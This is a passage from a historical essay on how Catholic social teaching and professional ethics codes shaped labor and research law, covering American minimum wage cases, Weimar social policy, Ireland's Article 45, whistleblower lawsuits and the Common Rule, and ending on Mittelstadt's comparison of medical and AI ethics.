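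The law differed most from what Ryan wanted in covering only women and minors, since he had called for a family wage for every adult man. But *Muller* had upheld limits on women's hours by treating women as a special case, so reformers thought a law for women had the best chance in court. Oregon had no uniform minimum wage that applied to men until 1967, according to the Oregon Secretary of State's *Oregon Minimum Wage Law Records*.

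### The law in the courts, 1913 to 1938

In October 1913 a paper box manufacturer, Frank Stettler, and one of his employees, Elmira Simpson, sued O'Hara's commission. They argued that it was exercising powers that belonged to the legislature and that the law violated Simpson's freedom of contract. Oregon's courts upheld the law, and both plaintiffs appealed to the US Supreme Court.

In *Simpson v. O'Hara* (1917), the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the Oregon ruling in a single sentence, "by an equally divided court." Justice Louis Brandeis took no part, having defended the law as a lawyer before he joined the court. Felix Frankfurter had taken over the defense from him. Dilg writes that the court upheld the law's constitutionality, which is slightly too strong, because a tie leaves the lower court's decision in place but sets no precedent. Oregon could go on enforcing its orders, but every other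 state remained in doubt.

The Consumers' League continued its legal defense work when Congress's minimum wage law for women in the District of Columbia was challenged in court. Its research secretary, Mary Dewson, sent out copies of the *Brief for Appellees*. In 1923 the Supreme Court struck the law down five to three in *Adkins v. Children's Hospital*. Justice George Sutherland objected that the law based wages only on what the worker needed and ignored the value of her work. If she needed more than her work was worth, he reasoned, society as a whole should bear the burden, not her employer.

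Ryan had put the employer's duty first and society's second. Sutherland also held that women, who had recently won the vote, no longer needed special restrictions on their contracts. That holding undercut the strategy of legislating for women first. The court used *Adkins* to strike down Arizona's law in 1925 and Arkansas's in 1927.

In 1937, the Supreme Court overruled *Adkins* by five votes to four in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish*. Elsie Parrish, a hotel chambermaid in Washington State, had sued for the difference between her pay and the state minimum of $14.50 for a 48-hour week, and the court ruled for her. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that women without bargaining power could not protect themselves against "the denial of a living wage." He also argued that taxpayers had to support workers whose pay was too low, which amounted to "a subsidy for unconscionable employers."

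Parrish won under a Washington law closely related to Oregon's. The title of the Washington State Legislature's *Minimum Wages for Women* (1913) describes an act to protect the "lives, health, morals" of women and minors through an industrial welfare commission. Oregon's bill stated the same purpose in nearly the same words, gave its commission the same name, and had passed Oregon's Senate some weeks earlier. Either Washington copied Oregon or both states used a common draft.

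Congress then passed the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which set a minimum of 25 cents an hour for men and women in industries that served interstate commerce. It required overtime pay after 44 hours a week. Dilg traces this act to Oregon's law. The best evidence for that is that committees of employers, workers and public members could recommend higher rates for an industry, much as Oregon's conferences did.

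But Congress itself chose the 25-cent rate and did not base it on anyone's cost of living. At that rate, a worker who worked 44 hours every week of the year would earn $572. Ryan had thought a family needed at least $600 in 1906, when prices were roughly a third lower.

### The Bishops' Program of 1919 and the New Deal

Ryan also drafted a much broader plan. In February 1919 four bishops issued it on behalf of the National Catholic War Council, the body that had coordinated Catholic support for the American war effort. Its official name was the Program of Social Reconstruction, but people usually call it the Bishops' Program. Ryan's admirers have often said that Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal enacted nearly all of it. The main items compare with federal law as follows:

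| Proposal in 1919 | Position at the end of 1938 |
|---|---|
| State minimum wage laws, with a family wage for men and individual support for women | Partly met: a federal minimum for both sexes in covered industries, with no family standard |
| Insurance against sickness, disability, unemployment and old age | Partly met: the Social Security Act of 1935 covered unemployment and old age |
| Workers' right to organize and bargain through representatives | Met for most private industry by the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 |
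| A federal tax to end the employment of children under 16 | The Supreme Court struck down the tax in 1922; the 1938 act barred most such work in covered industries |
| A permanent national employment service | Met by an act of 1933 |
| Public housing for workers in cities | Begun under the Housing Act of 1937 |
| Continuation of the wartime labor board | Not met: it closed in 1919, and the labor board of 1935 protected union rights but did not set wages |
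| Equal pay for women doing the same work as men | Not met: no general federal law until 1963 |
| Farms for returning soldiers | Not met: Congress did not adopt the plan |
| Cooperative stores to lower prices | Left to consumers |
| Control of monopolies and heavy taxes on large incomes, inheritances and excess profits | Partly met: Congress raised taxes on the rich in 1935, and the main antitrust laws predated 1919 |
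| A share for workers in management and, eventually, ownership | Not met |

"Nearly all" is therefore an overstatement unless partial measures count as full ones. The proposals that did best also had the support of unions, social insurance experts or the Democratic Party. The family wage and worker ownership, which mattered most to Ryan's idea of a just economy, made no progress in Congress.

It is also doubtful that the document caused what did pass. Ryan had already asked for a minimum wage and for insurance against unemployment, illness and old age in his 1909 program, and the American Catholic History Classroom notes that many of those proposals were old even then. By the mid-1920s many Catholics had repudiated the Bishops' Program. The laws came more than a decade later, after the Depression and Roosevelt's election had produced large majorities for them. Ryan's Social Action Department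 did keep the ideas in circulation among Catholics in the meantime, which may have made it easier for Catholic voters and politicians to support the New Deal.

### Would the laws have come without Ryan?

Massachusetts passed the first American minimum wage law in 1912. Its commission could only publish the names of employers who refused to pay the minimum, so Oregon's later law counts as the first compulsory one. Oregon's committee had the Massachusetts law to work from, and O'Hara openly borrowed from it in his draft.

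Prasch (2010), in *Monsignor John Ryan on the ethics and economics of minimum wage legislation*, writes that the American states modeled their laws on those of Australia, New Zealand and England. Kelley (1913), in *Minimum Wage Laws*, an address to social workers in Seattle, recalled that delegates from the English Anti-Sweating League had made the most valuable contribution to a conference of consumers' leagues in Geneva five years earlier. Leo had also recommended boards, but reformers studied existing ones to learn how to run them.

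Catholics ran the campaign with other reformers. Kelley started the Oregon survey, and Frankfurter argued the case in Washington. According to the Oregon Encyclopedia, Millie Trumbull, a child labor campaigner, lobbied for the bill alongside O'Hara and Gleason and served as the commission's secretary from 1917 to 1931, far longer than Gleason did. Nine states had minimum wage laws by the end of 1913. A national network of reformers explains this spread better than one priest's students do. Without O'Hara, Oregon would probably have passed a similar law within a few years, though perhaps not in 1913 and perhaps with a weaker commission.

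Many people argued for a minimum wage on grounds that Ryan considered incomplete. Sidney Webb, an English socialist, called industries that paid less than subsistence "parasitic" because families or the public had to make up the difference. Hughes's remark about a subsidy in *Parrish* follows the same logic. Ryan agreed that low wages harmed society, but objected that this argument valued workers for their usefulness to everyone else. He thought they had a right to a living wage for their own sake.

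The difference showed in what each man wanted to do with people who could not earn the minimum. Webb wanted to stop what he called the production of "unfortunate parasites" and to isolate existing ones from the community. Taussig expected a minimum wage to cause unemployment, but thought that forcing society to deal with the unemployable might be a merit of the proposal. He wanted to confine those he considered hereditarily unfit and prevent them from having children.

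Hammond, whose paper appeared in the proceedings of a pro-life scholars' group, argues that belief in the sacredness of each person kept Ryan from such excesses. *A Living Wage* supports this argument, since Ryan explicitly denied there that less useful lives were worth less. But Ryan belonged to the American Eugenics Society for a time in the 1920s. Hammond acknowledges this and replies that membership doesn't show which policies Ryan favored. That is fair, but the belief did not keep Ryan out of the eugenics movement.

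Oregon's law let the commission license employers to pay less than the minimum to women with disabilities or women weakened by age. The law followed neither Webb nor Ryan on this point. The women could keep their jobs and were not isolated, but nobody had to make up the difference between their pay and a living wage.

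## Catholic parties, unions and constitutions

In Oregon, O'Hara and Gleason could draft a bill and run the commission it created, but they needed other people's votes to pass it. German Catholics had their own party, the Centre Party, which Catholic politicians founded in 1870. It won only 12 to 14 percent of the vote in the national elections of 1920 to 1928, but it stood in the middle of a divided parliament and sat in every cabinet from 1919 until 1932. One of its deputies, the priest Heinrich Brauns, was labor minister for eight of those years.

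A party like this can do more than an individual reformer. Its deputies vote together, so a larger party that needs their votes must offer something in return. The smaller party can ask for a ministry, whose officials then draft the bills. If a bill fails, the party can bring it back after the next election. But it must also make concessions to its coalition partners and to its own supporters, who in the Centre's case included employers and farmers as well as workers.

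Two other organizations connected the party to Catholic workers. The Volksverein, a mass association for popular education founded in 1890, had close ties to the party (Fleckenstein 1993, *Katholische Initiativen*). The Christian trade union movement began among miners in Essen in 1894 and admitted Protestants as well as Catholics. Its general secretary from 1903 to 1929, Adam Stegerwald, was also a Centre politician. He served as prime minister of Prussia in 1921 and as national labor minister from 1930 (Weimarer Republik, *Adam Stegerwald*).

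For about a decade before the First World War, a faction in the Church called the integralists tried to keep Catholic workers out of interdenominational unions. Pius X settled the matter in a 1912 encyclical, in which he preferred purely Catholic associations but tolerated the mixed unions. Some bishops had wanted Catholics to leave these unions, which later gave Brauns his political base.

### How much Brauns owed to the encyclical

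According to Hubert Mockenhaupt's admiring sketch in Morsey's *Zeitgeschichte in Lebensbildern* (2022), Brauns, a tailor's son from Cologne, was already speaking at workers' meetings at sixteen, in about 1884, seven years before *Rerum Novarum*. As a young priest in Krefeld, a textile city, he sat with weavers at their looms to discuss politics, and in 1891 he lectured on the Church's role in social policy. From 1895 he had a mining parish near Essen and spent his Sundays at union meetings, where the police took notes. A senior official tried to get the archdiocese to move him, claiming he was making socialist promises to the workers.

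Brauns therefore knew Leo's teaching, but by the time the encyclical reached him, he had already made up his mind and was part of an existing movement. He took his general approach to social policy from Franz Hitze, an older priest and member of parliament. The encyclical probably helped men like Brauns most by giving them an answer to Catholics who thought unions were dangerous.

Brauns left the Church out of his own explanation of the laws of the 1920s. In *Neue Wege der Sozialpolitik*, an essay for the labor ministry's tenth anniversary, he attributed them to the new political weight of workers, the defeat of the revolutionary left, postwar poverty and the goodwill of much of the middle class. He named two guiding ideas, recognition of the worker as a person and security of livelihood. Both Leo and most socialists would have agreed with these. Brauns also had some reason not to emphasize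 papal teaching, since his Social Democratic successor edited the volume.

### What he inherited and what he added

The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Zeittafel sozialpolitischer Gesetze und Verordnungen* lists several hundred laws and ordinances from Brauns's time in office. That number overstates how much he reformed, because a great many of the entries for 1922 and 1923 only adjust insurance payments to inflation. Several of the period's most important labor rules also predate his appointment in June 1920.

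| Measure | Origin | Brauns's part |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-hour day (1918) | A deal between unions and employers during the revolution, which the new government put into decrees | Loosened it in December 1923 |
| Legal force for collective agreements (December 1918) | The revolutionary government | Built arbitration on top of it |
| Article 165 of the constitution (1919), recognizing unions and promising workers' councils | Prepared under Gustav Bauer, a Social Democrat, with the other governing parties | A member of the assembly that adopted it |
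| Works Councils Act (February 1920) | A government under Social Democratic leadership, with a revolutionary council movement to its left | As a deputy, helped Hitze keep the councils' powers limited |
| Minimum pay for people working at home (June 1923) | His ministry | Main sponsor |
| State arbitration of wage disputes (October 1923) | His 1922 bill, enacted by emergency powers | Main sponsor |
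| Labor courts (December 1926) | His ministry | Main sponsor |
| Unemployment insurance (July 1927) | Public relief dating from November 1918 | Turned relief into insurance |

The law on home work came closest to Leo's wage teaching. Brauns reasoned that workers could normally protect themselves through strong unions, but people sewing or rolling cigars at home had none, so the state had to secure them a sufficient minimum wage. For other work, he meant to leave wages to collective bargaining, much as Leo had preferred.

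In practice the state intervened in wage disputes. In *Das Schlichtungswesen* (1922), the speech that introduced his arbitration bill, Brauns accepted the right to strike but said that everyone involved had a duty to keep disputes to a minimum. Under the ordinance of October 1923, an official arbitrator could propose a wage settlement, and the state could make it binding even if one side refused. This gave a third party more power over wages than almost anything in Leo's letter did, and it gave employers a grievance against the state. In November 1928, a few months after Brauns left office, steel companies in the Ruhr locked out more than 200,000 workers over a binding award.

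The unemployment act went furthest beyond the encyclical. Leo had recommended that workers' associations keep a fund for members in distress. Under the 1927 act, anyone who had paid 26 weekly contributions could draw benefits for half a year after losing a job, and workers in badly hit trades and districts could get further support. Brauns thought this solved a good part of the social question without replacing capitalism.

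### What the coalitions changed

The eight-hour day was weakened most. In December 1923, after the Social Democrats had left the government and the currency had collapsed, an ordinance kept eight hours as the principle but let collective agreements set longer days. Brauns defended this as a concession to economic ruin. In 1926 he proposed a single act to combine and improve all the rules on worker protection, but he could not get it passed. Six years after the ordinance, he still described the question of the eight-hour day as unsettled.

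Other proposals passed in altered form. Miners and employers had each held half the seats on the board of the miners' insurance fund, and Brauns wanted the miners to have more say. After what he called a fierce fight, the 1926 law gave them 60 percent. Eissrich (2019), in *Visions of Socialization and Political Reality*, found that he also offered the left limited concessions on public ownership, for example on coal, but opposed any general move away from capitalism. Communists called him the employers' minister, and liberal businessmen called him the minister of the unemployed.

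Germany passed unemployment insurance under one of the most conservative cabinets of the decade. An SZ Photo caption of the cabinet names four ministers from the German National People's Party, which stood well to the right of the Centre. The Social Democrats supported the act from opposition. German History in Documents and Images' *Reichstag Debate on the Unemployment Insurance Act (1927)* reproduces the debate, in which their speaker Peter Graßmann reported that some people considered the act the summit of what was possible and others a leap in the dark. He pressed for employers and workers to run the scheme themselves. The Centre could get a law like this from a right-wing coalition because its partners needed the Centre and the Social Democrats would vote for the law anyway.

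The Centre's place in the middle protected Brauns only as long as his party wanted him. In 1928 the new Social Democratic chancellor said he could not do without Brauns, but the Centre's leaders dropped him for reasons of coalition politics. The chancellor's coalition, the last before Hitler with a majority in parliament, broke up in March 1930 over whether to raise unemployment contributions by half a percentage point. Timm (1952), in *Die deutsche Sozialpolitik und der Bruch der Großen Koalition im März 1930*, asked why parties would risk parliamentary democracy over something so small, and inferred that it must have mattered enormously to them. In 1933 the Nazis destroyed the Christian unions, and the Centre, which had voted for Hitler's emergency powers in March, dissolved itself in July.

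The Centre probably made these laws stronger, as one would expect from cross-national studies of Christian democratic government. Germany might have had similar laws without the party, since the Social Democrats wanted most of them and Britain had introduced unemployment insurance in 1911 without any Catholic party. But the Social Democrats never had a majority, and without the Centre their likely partners were liberals who depended more heavily on business. It is much less certain that the Centre would have acted differently if Leo had never written.

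### Sunday rest and the limits of a constitutional clause

German law has protected free Sundays, one of Leo's demands, for an unusually long time. Patch (2021) describes an alliance between the churches and the socialist labor movement, formed in the 1890s, to stop most industrial work on Sundays. The main statute dates from June 1, 1891, just over two weeks after *Rerum Novarum*. Parliament had been considering the bill for a year, so the encyclical can't have caused it. The 1919 constitution protected Sunday as a day of rest, and West Germany's 1949 constitution incorporated the clause.

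The constitutional text stayed the same, but which factories could run on Sundays also depended on how many organizations were prepared to fight for the clause. In the 1950s, Patch writes, steel managers persuaded the unions that continuous production would benefit them too. The Protestant church retreated, but the Catholic Church campaigned against the change from 1952 to 1961 and won part of what it wanted. Sunday work in industry stayed rare until the 1980s. After reunification in 1990, the influence of the churches and unions fell quickly.

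### Ireland: a constitutional promise without a court

Ireland's constitution of 1937 contains a much fuller statement of Catholic social teaching than Germany's. *Directive Principles, Political Constitutionalism, and Constitutional Culture* (Kenny and Musgrove McCann, 2022) identifies Pius XI's 1931 encyclical *Quadragesimo Anno* as a key influence on Irish political thought of the time. Article 45 tells the state to aim its policy at securing an adequate livelihood for all citizens, distributing resources to serve the common good, and settling as many families as practicable on the land. The state must also look after "the infirm, the widow, the orphan, and the aged."

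But Article 45 opens by reserving these principles to parliament and barring courts from considering them when applying the constitution. An earlier draft had put similar provisions in the enforceable section on property. Civil servants objected that judges could read almost anything into them, and the Department of Finance warned that they might "recoil like a boomerang on the Government of some future day." Éamon de Valera's government kept the promises but moved them into a separate article that courts could not enforce. On the three tests of legal hardness, Article 45 has an imperative tone, little precision and, by design, no delegation.

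Judges mostly obeyed the ban on courts using Article 45. The main exception is *Murtagh Properties v. Cleary*, a High Court case from the early 1970s and the best-known judicial use of this Catholic text about protecting workers. A union had picketed pubs to stop them from employing women as bar staff. Justice John Kenny ruled against the union, which stopped the picket and protected the women's jobs. He reasoned that the ban covered only the article's use in making laws, so a judge could still consult it to discover whether a citizen had some other constitutional right. Because the article gives "men and women equally" a right to an adequate livelihood, he concluded that the women had such a constitutional right and that the picket violated it. A few later High Court judgments used the article in a similar way. In 2001 the Irish courts said they had no power to recognize new social and economic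 rights.

Politicians rarely cited Article 45, though its wording suggests it was meant to guide them. Kenny and Musgrove McCann searched the debates of the Dáil, the lower house, from 1937 to the summer of 2021 and found 66 occasions when a speaker used the article to argue about policy. Thirty were in the first ten years and only six after 1998, a period that included a banking collapse and a housing crisis. Nearly all the speakers were in opposition. William Norton, the Labour Party leader, told ministers in 1944 that they should treat the article as the standard for their bills. He became minister for social welfare in 1948, and references fell to ten over the following decade. In 1946 another deputy described going through the constitution for help with an amendment and seemed surprised to find the article there.

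The researchers could find no Irish statute that refers directly to Article 45. They admit that it could have influenced ministers who never mentioned it, but they doubt this, because a government accused of ignoring the article had good reason to say it was following it. India's 1950 constitution copied the Irish approach of listing principles that courts cannot enforce, and added the principle that workers should have a living wage. In India, by contrast, at least 131 statutes have invoked the principles, according to a count that Kenny and Musgrove McCann quote. In 1954 India's Supreme Court relied on the living wage principle to uphold a minimum wage law against a mill owner, and later judges used the principles to develop enforceable rights.

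The two texts are too similar for their wording to explain the difference. Kenny and Musgrove McCann attribute it to political and legal culture but admit that they can't fully explain the Irish failure. Some Irish reformers have concluded that the bar on court enforcement was the mistake. The Citizens' Assembly's *ESC Rights* records that a constitutional convention recommended a duty to realize such rights progressively, within available resources, which courts could apply, though 43 percent wanted further study first.

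### Costa Rica: the archbishop and the communists

Costa Rica put similar teaching into its constitution six years after Ireland, but it also passed a labor code that labor courts could apply. President Rafael Ángel Calderón Guardia, a doctor who had encountered Catholic social thought as a student in Belgium, took office in 1940. He created a social insurance fund in 1941 and the next year asked Congress to add a chapter of "social guarantees" to the constitution. The chapter, adopted in July 1943, promised a minimum wage, limits on hours, and the rights to form unions and to strike. Congress passed the labor code that August.

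By then he needed allies, because he had lost the support of many coffee planters and merchants over his reforms and his wartime measures against German-owned property. The Communist Party, under Manuel Mora, had organized banana workers and could supply votes and crowds. In June 1943 it dissolved and re-formed under a new name with a milder program. Mora wrote to Víctor Sanabria, the archbishop of San José, to ask whether Catholics could now join, and Sanabria replied that they could with a clear conscience. The wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union made this cooperation easier.

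The president could propose laws, the communists had organized workers, and the archbishop could keep Catholics from treating the arrangement as a sin. Credit for the content is hard to divide. Communists had been demanding a minimum wage and an eight-hour day since their party's founding in 1931, but Calderón sent his proposal to Congress before the formal alliance, and the text includes openly Catholic language. The guarantees refer to further rights that may follow from "the Christian principle of social justice," and the code uses nearly the same phrase. That wording is good evidence of where the president's ideas came from, although it also reassured Catholics who disliked his new allies.

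The reforms survived the defeat of the people who had made them. In 1948 José Figueres won a short civil war, drove Calderón and Mora into exile and banned the communists. He kept the labor code, and the 1949 constitution kept the guarantees. Before the communists laid down their arms, they had obtained a promise that the social reforms would stay. Figueres also had Catholic union support. His labor minister, the priest Benjamín Núñez, had led a union federation called Rerum Novarum, which Sanabria had encouraged as an alternative to the communist one. There were organized workers on both sides of the war, so abolishing the code would have been risky for anyone.

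Even so, the code originally left out farms with five or fewer permanent workers, a large exemption in a country of smallholders, and it severely restricted strikes in agriculture.

### *Quadragesimo Anno* and the corporatist dictatorships

Pius XI published *Quadragesimo Anno* in the middle of the Depression, on the fortieth anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. He called for a family wage more firmly than Leo had, though he allowed that a firm's condition and the general level of employment should affect the amount. He thought the labor market had split society into two armies, buyers and sellers of labor. His larger proposal was for the owners, managers and workers of each industry to belong to one organization and run the industry's affairs together. Supporters usually call this arrangement corporatism.

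Pius attached conditions. The state should leave to smaller groups whatever they could do for themselves, and people should be free to join associations or not, both inside and outside these bodies. He also discussed the system Mussolini had built in Italy, without naming the country, and worried that the state there was taking the place of free activity. But in the same passage he listed among the system's obvious advantages that "socialist organizations and their activities are repressed."

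Austria's chancellor, Engelbert Dollfuss, belonged to the Catholic Christian Social Party. He stopped parliament from meeting in March 1933 and said publicly that he meant to put the encyclical's principles into practice. In February 1934 his forces defeated a Social Democratic uprising with artillery. He banned the Social Democrats and their unions and set up a single government-controlled union federation. The constitution he proclaimed on May 1 invoked God as the source of all law and described Austria as a Christian state on a corporative basis.

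António de Oliveira Salazar, who entered politics through Portugal's Catholic movement, gave the country a corporative constitution in 1933. That September, a labor statute banned strikes and lockouts. Existing unions had to become government-supervised "national unions" or close. Police crushed an attempted general strike the following January.

Defenders of both men could argue that the two were carrying out the pope's teaching. Both were practicing Catholics who had studied these ideas before taking power, and class cooperation was at the center of the encyclical. Pius had left the form of government open and had counted the suppression of socialists as an advantage. Austria's bishops supported Dollfuss, and the Vatican did not publicly say that he had badly misread the encyclical.

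The order of events is one reason to call *Quadragesimo Anno* a pretext. Dollfuss got rid of parliament more than a year before he produced a Catholic constitution. Mussolini, whose protection he needed against Hitler, had been urging him to crush the Social Democrats. Salazar's labor statute borrowed heavily from Italy's Labor Charter of 1927, which was four years older than the encyclical, so the encyclical cannot have been the original source of that part of the Portuguese system.

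Austria and Portugal each took only months to abolish free unions, which both popes had defended, but they were much slower to build the new occupational bodies. The Austrian constitution provided for seven, and only two, for farming and the civil service, were working when Germany annexed the country in 1938. Portugal did not create its first full corporations, which were supposed to unite employers and workers, until 1957.

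Selective use best describes this record, though Portugal came closer than Austria to using the teaching as a pretext. The dictators adopted the teaching's hostility to class conflict but put off the self-governing bodies, which would have limited their power. The encyclical made this easy because Pius did not say who should choose the new bodies' leaders, or what workers could do if the government chose them. The Portuguese regime did not always tolerate Catholics who held it to the whole text. Abel Varzim, a priest who edited a Catholic workers' newspaper, used the Church's social teaching to criticize the corporative system, and in 1948 the paper had to close.

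## Professional codes in employment law and medical research

Papal teaching needed a party, a president or a dictator to give it force outside the Church. A profession starts with more power because it decides who belongs to it. The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted its first code of ethics in 1847 and took much of it from Thomas Percival, an English physician whose reports on fever in the mills also helped bring about the 1802 factory act. The AMA could expel doctors, but they could still see patients.

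Many codes still work this way. Under the Colorado Society of CPAs' *Code of Professional Conduct*, compliance depends mainly on accountants' own understanding and goodwill, then on peer pressure, and finally on discipline. Membership in the society is voluntary, so an accountant can escape its code by resigning.

A code has more force when the state makes obeying it a condition of the license to practice. Lawyers in New Jersey must follow rules set by the state's Supreme Court, according to New Jersey Courts, and a lawyer who misappropriates clients' money loses the right to practice. The court adapted most of those rules from a model by the American Bar Association, a private body.

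Courts can also treat a code as evidence of proper conduct. A client who sues a lawyer for negligence has to show that the lawyer fell below the profession's standard of care. Under the bar association's model rules, breaking a rule does not by itself give the client a claim, but a court may count it as evidence. This gives the code only weak legal force, since a jury can still find that the lawyer was careful enough.

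These routes are all used against professionals who break their code. Professionals who lose a job for obeying it need a different protection, which American courts began to offer only recently.

### The doctor who stopped work on a drug

Most American workers have no fixed term of employment, and the traditional rule let an employer dismiss them for any reason or none. Grace Pierce worked at Ortho Pharmaceutical on these terms. In 1975 she was the only medical doctor on a team developing loperamide, a liquid for diarrhea in infants, children and old people. The formula contained saccharin, which some researchers suspected of causing cancer. The team first agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States. A version with less saccharin might have taken about three months to develop, but everyone except Pierce decided to go ahead with the existing one, apparently after a directive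 from the marketing division.

The next step was to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test the drug on people. Pierce thought that continuing would violate the Hippocratic oath. Her supervisor took her off the project, and she resigned in June, believing the company was demoting her. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), the Supreme Court of New Jersey assumed for the sake of argument that Ortho had forced her out over the dispute.

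The court then created a new claim for employees dismissed for refusing an act that would violate "a clear mandate of public policy." Judges could look for that policy in statutes, regulations, earlier decisions and, "in certain instances," a professional code of ethics. The majority reasoned that professionals have a special duty to follow their profession's recognized code as well as the law, and that this duty may oblige them to refuse an order. Personal conscience was not enough to support a claim, so although Pierce could refuse work she thought wrong, Ortho could dismiss her for it.

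The court adopted the rule Pierce needed but ruled against her. The oath's promise to "never do harm to anyone" did not specifically forbid research on a drug that could not be given to patients without government approval, and Ortho had not yet applied for it. Pierce had testified that she did not know whether the saccharin was unsafe, only that it was controversial, and she accepted that her supervisor was entitled to his opinion. Her lawyer conceded that Pierce would not ask a jury to decide whether it was dangerous. The majority treated the dispute as a disagreement between doctors and predicted "chaos" if any one of them could stop a project. It would have viewed the case very differently if the FDA had refused permission and Ortho had tested the drug anyway.

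Justice Pashman agreed with the new rule but wanted to let Pierce's case go to trial. He pointed to more detailed texts on medical experiments, including the Nuremberg Code, two versions of the Declaration of Helsinki and the AMA's own research guidelines. The majority answered that Pierce hadn't relied on them. That seems harsh, because the court had only just announced that such codes could matter. But these texts might not have helped her, since they set rules for experiments on people and she had refused to help prepare an application for one.

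### The accountant who found no benefits

Diana Mariani, a certified public accountant, joined Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Colorado in 1987. By her account, she complained about several accounting practices, such as lowering the fees charged to a life insurance company to make it look profitable. She later worked on documents for a proposed merger with the Blue Cross companies of New Mexico and Nevada. She said her supervisor told her to quantify the benefits of the merger or lose her job. She could find none, because both companies were insolvent. Blue Cross dismissed her in February 1991 and called it a restructuring.

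In *Rocky Mount. Hosp. & Med. Serv. v. Mariani* (1996), the Supreme Court of Colorado ruled that Mariani could sue. She relied on Rule 7.3 of the state's rules for accountants, which forbids them to "knowingly misrepresent facts" or to subordinate their judgment to others. The rule is much more exact than the Hippocratic oath. Mariani had to show only that her employer wanted her to report benefits from the merger that she believed to be false, not that the merger was unwise. The court ordered a new trial and did not decide whether her account was true.

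Rule 7.3 was also closer to law to begin with, because it came from the State Board of Accountancy, which makes its rules under a statute and can discipline accountants who break them. The court wrote about professional codes in general, but the rule it applied was a state regulation. A case based on the same words in the private society's code would be harder, and the court in *Mariani* didn't decide it.

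Blue Cross argued that codes are too varied and vague to give employers fair warning. The court replied that relying only on statutes doesn't avoid this problem, because judges still have to decide which statutes express public policy. Courts in other states have sided with employers. California's supreme court held in 1992 that public policy must rest on a constitutional or statutory provision, though it later accepted some regulations. Many of the leading AI companies have their headquarters in California, where an engineer who loses a job for following a computing society's code would also need to point to a statute or regulation.

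In the states that do accept codes, the two cases suggest these conditions:

- The provision must protect the public. A rule that serves only the profession's interests or deals with technical matters won't do.
- It must be definite enough for both employer and employee to know what it requires.
- The act the employer demanded must breach it. A debatable professional judgment is not enough.
- In Colorado, the employer must have known, or had reason to know, why the employee refused.
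- The public interest in the rule must outweigh the employer's need to make ordinary business decisions.

New Jersey later added another condition for claims under its whistleblower statute. In 2008 James Hitesman, a nurse, became convinced that an infection was spreading through the nursing home where he worked. He complained to his managers, called health officials under a false name and gave partly redacted patient records to a television station. The home fired him. A jury found in his favor but awarded no damages, and an appeals court reversed the verdict.

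In *James Hitesman v. Bridgeway, Inc* (2014), the state's supreme court agreed with the appeals court and held that an employee who accuses an employer of bad care must cite a code that governs the employer and separates acceptable care from unacceptable care. The nurses' code of ethics contained no standard for how a nursing home should control infection. Most professional codes address individuals, so this requirement excludes many of them.

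### From Nuremberg to the federal research rules

Regulators made more use of the texts that Pashman listed. The Nuremberg Code is part of a 1947 judgment by an American military tribunal against German doctors who had experimented on prisoners. It drew partly on principles drafted by Andrew Ivy, the AMA's representative at the trial. The AMA approved them in December 1946, the month the trial opened, and Ivy testified that they were the profession's standard. The defense could fairly object that the AMA had written them down only after the crimes. The Code's ten points made the subject's voluntary consent essential and required the experimenter to stop if injury, disability or death became likely.

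No American agency was required to apply the code to American researchers. The secretary of defense adopted it for military research in 1953, but his memorandum was top secret, so many of the researchers it covered could not read it.

The World Medical Association, a federation of national medical bodies, adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964. The declaration distinguished research that might help the patient from research with a purely scientific purpose. The American Medical Association endorsed it two years later. The 1975 revision called for an independent committee to review each study, though the US Public Health Service had required committee review for its own grants since 1966.

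That same service was running the Tuskegee study. From 1932 it followed about 400 Black men with syphilis in Alabama without treating them. The service let the men believe they were receiving care and withheld penicillin after it had become the standard cure. Doctors could read reports of the study in medical journals. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service tracing venereal disease, objected internally in 1966 and 1968, but officials decided to continue the study. He eventually gave documents to a reporter, and the Associated Press published the story in July 1972.

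Congress passed the National Research Act two years later. The act required institutions applying for federal health research grants to have a board review studies on people, and it created a commission to identify the ethical principles behind such research. The commission's Belmont Report tied the principle of respect for persons to informed consent, beneficence to weighing risks against benefits, and justice to the fair selection of subjects. The health department revised its regulations in 1981 in light of the report, and in 1991 fifteen federal departments and agencies adopted a shared version known as the Common Rule.

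| Step | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuremberg Code (1947) | None for most American researchers | Moderate: ten points, with consent always required | None after the trial; the experimenter decides |
| Declaration of Helsinki (1964, revised 1975) | Professional only | Higher: separate rules for research with and without a benefit to the patient | Independent committee from 1975, with no legal power |
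| National Research Act (1974) | A condition of federal health grants | Low: Congress left the details to the department | High: a review board at each institution |
| Belmont Report (1978) | None by itself | Moderate: three principles, each with a practice | None |
| Common Rule (1991) | Binding on research that the participating agencies conduct or fund | High: lists what researchers must tell subjects and who must sit on a board | High: boards can stop a study, and agencies can suspend funding |

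Regulators used these powers in 2001, when they briefly suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins University after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study. But the Common Rule is tied to federal funding. The FDA has similar requirements for drug and device trials, whoever pays for them, but other private research can fall outside both sets of rules. Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the Common Rule when it altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users in 2012 to study their moods.

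The codes contributed content to these laws, especially consent and review by a committee, but they probably didn't determine when the laws passed. Congress first required consent for experimental drugs in 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects abroad, and it passed the 1974 act after Tuskegee. Regulators also remained free to stop using the codes. The FDA once required many foreign drug studies to follow a particular version of the Declaration of Helsinki, but dropped the reference in 2008 after the medical association revised the text.

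### Mittelstadt's comparison of medicine and AI

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, counted at least 84 public and private initiatives that had published principles for AI. Reviewers had found that many of these converged on principles close to the four used in medical ethics: autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Mittelstadt thought this agreement meant little, because words like "fairness" can hide disagreement until someone has to apply them. He also argued that medicine had four things that helped its principles work and that AI development lacked.

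**Common aims and fiduciary duties.** Doctors and patients both want the patient to get well, and the law requires doctors to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient. The company that buys a system, the person who uses it and the person it judges may want different things, and the developer's main legal duty is to its shareholders. This is still largely true in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a public purpose, but only shareholders can sue them for failing to do so. Medicine in industry looks more like AI development than Mittelstadt's contrast suggests, though. Pierce was a company doctor, and the company won when her view of the patients' interests conflicted with its plans.

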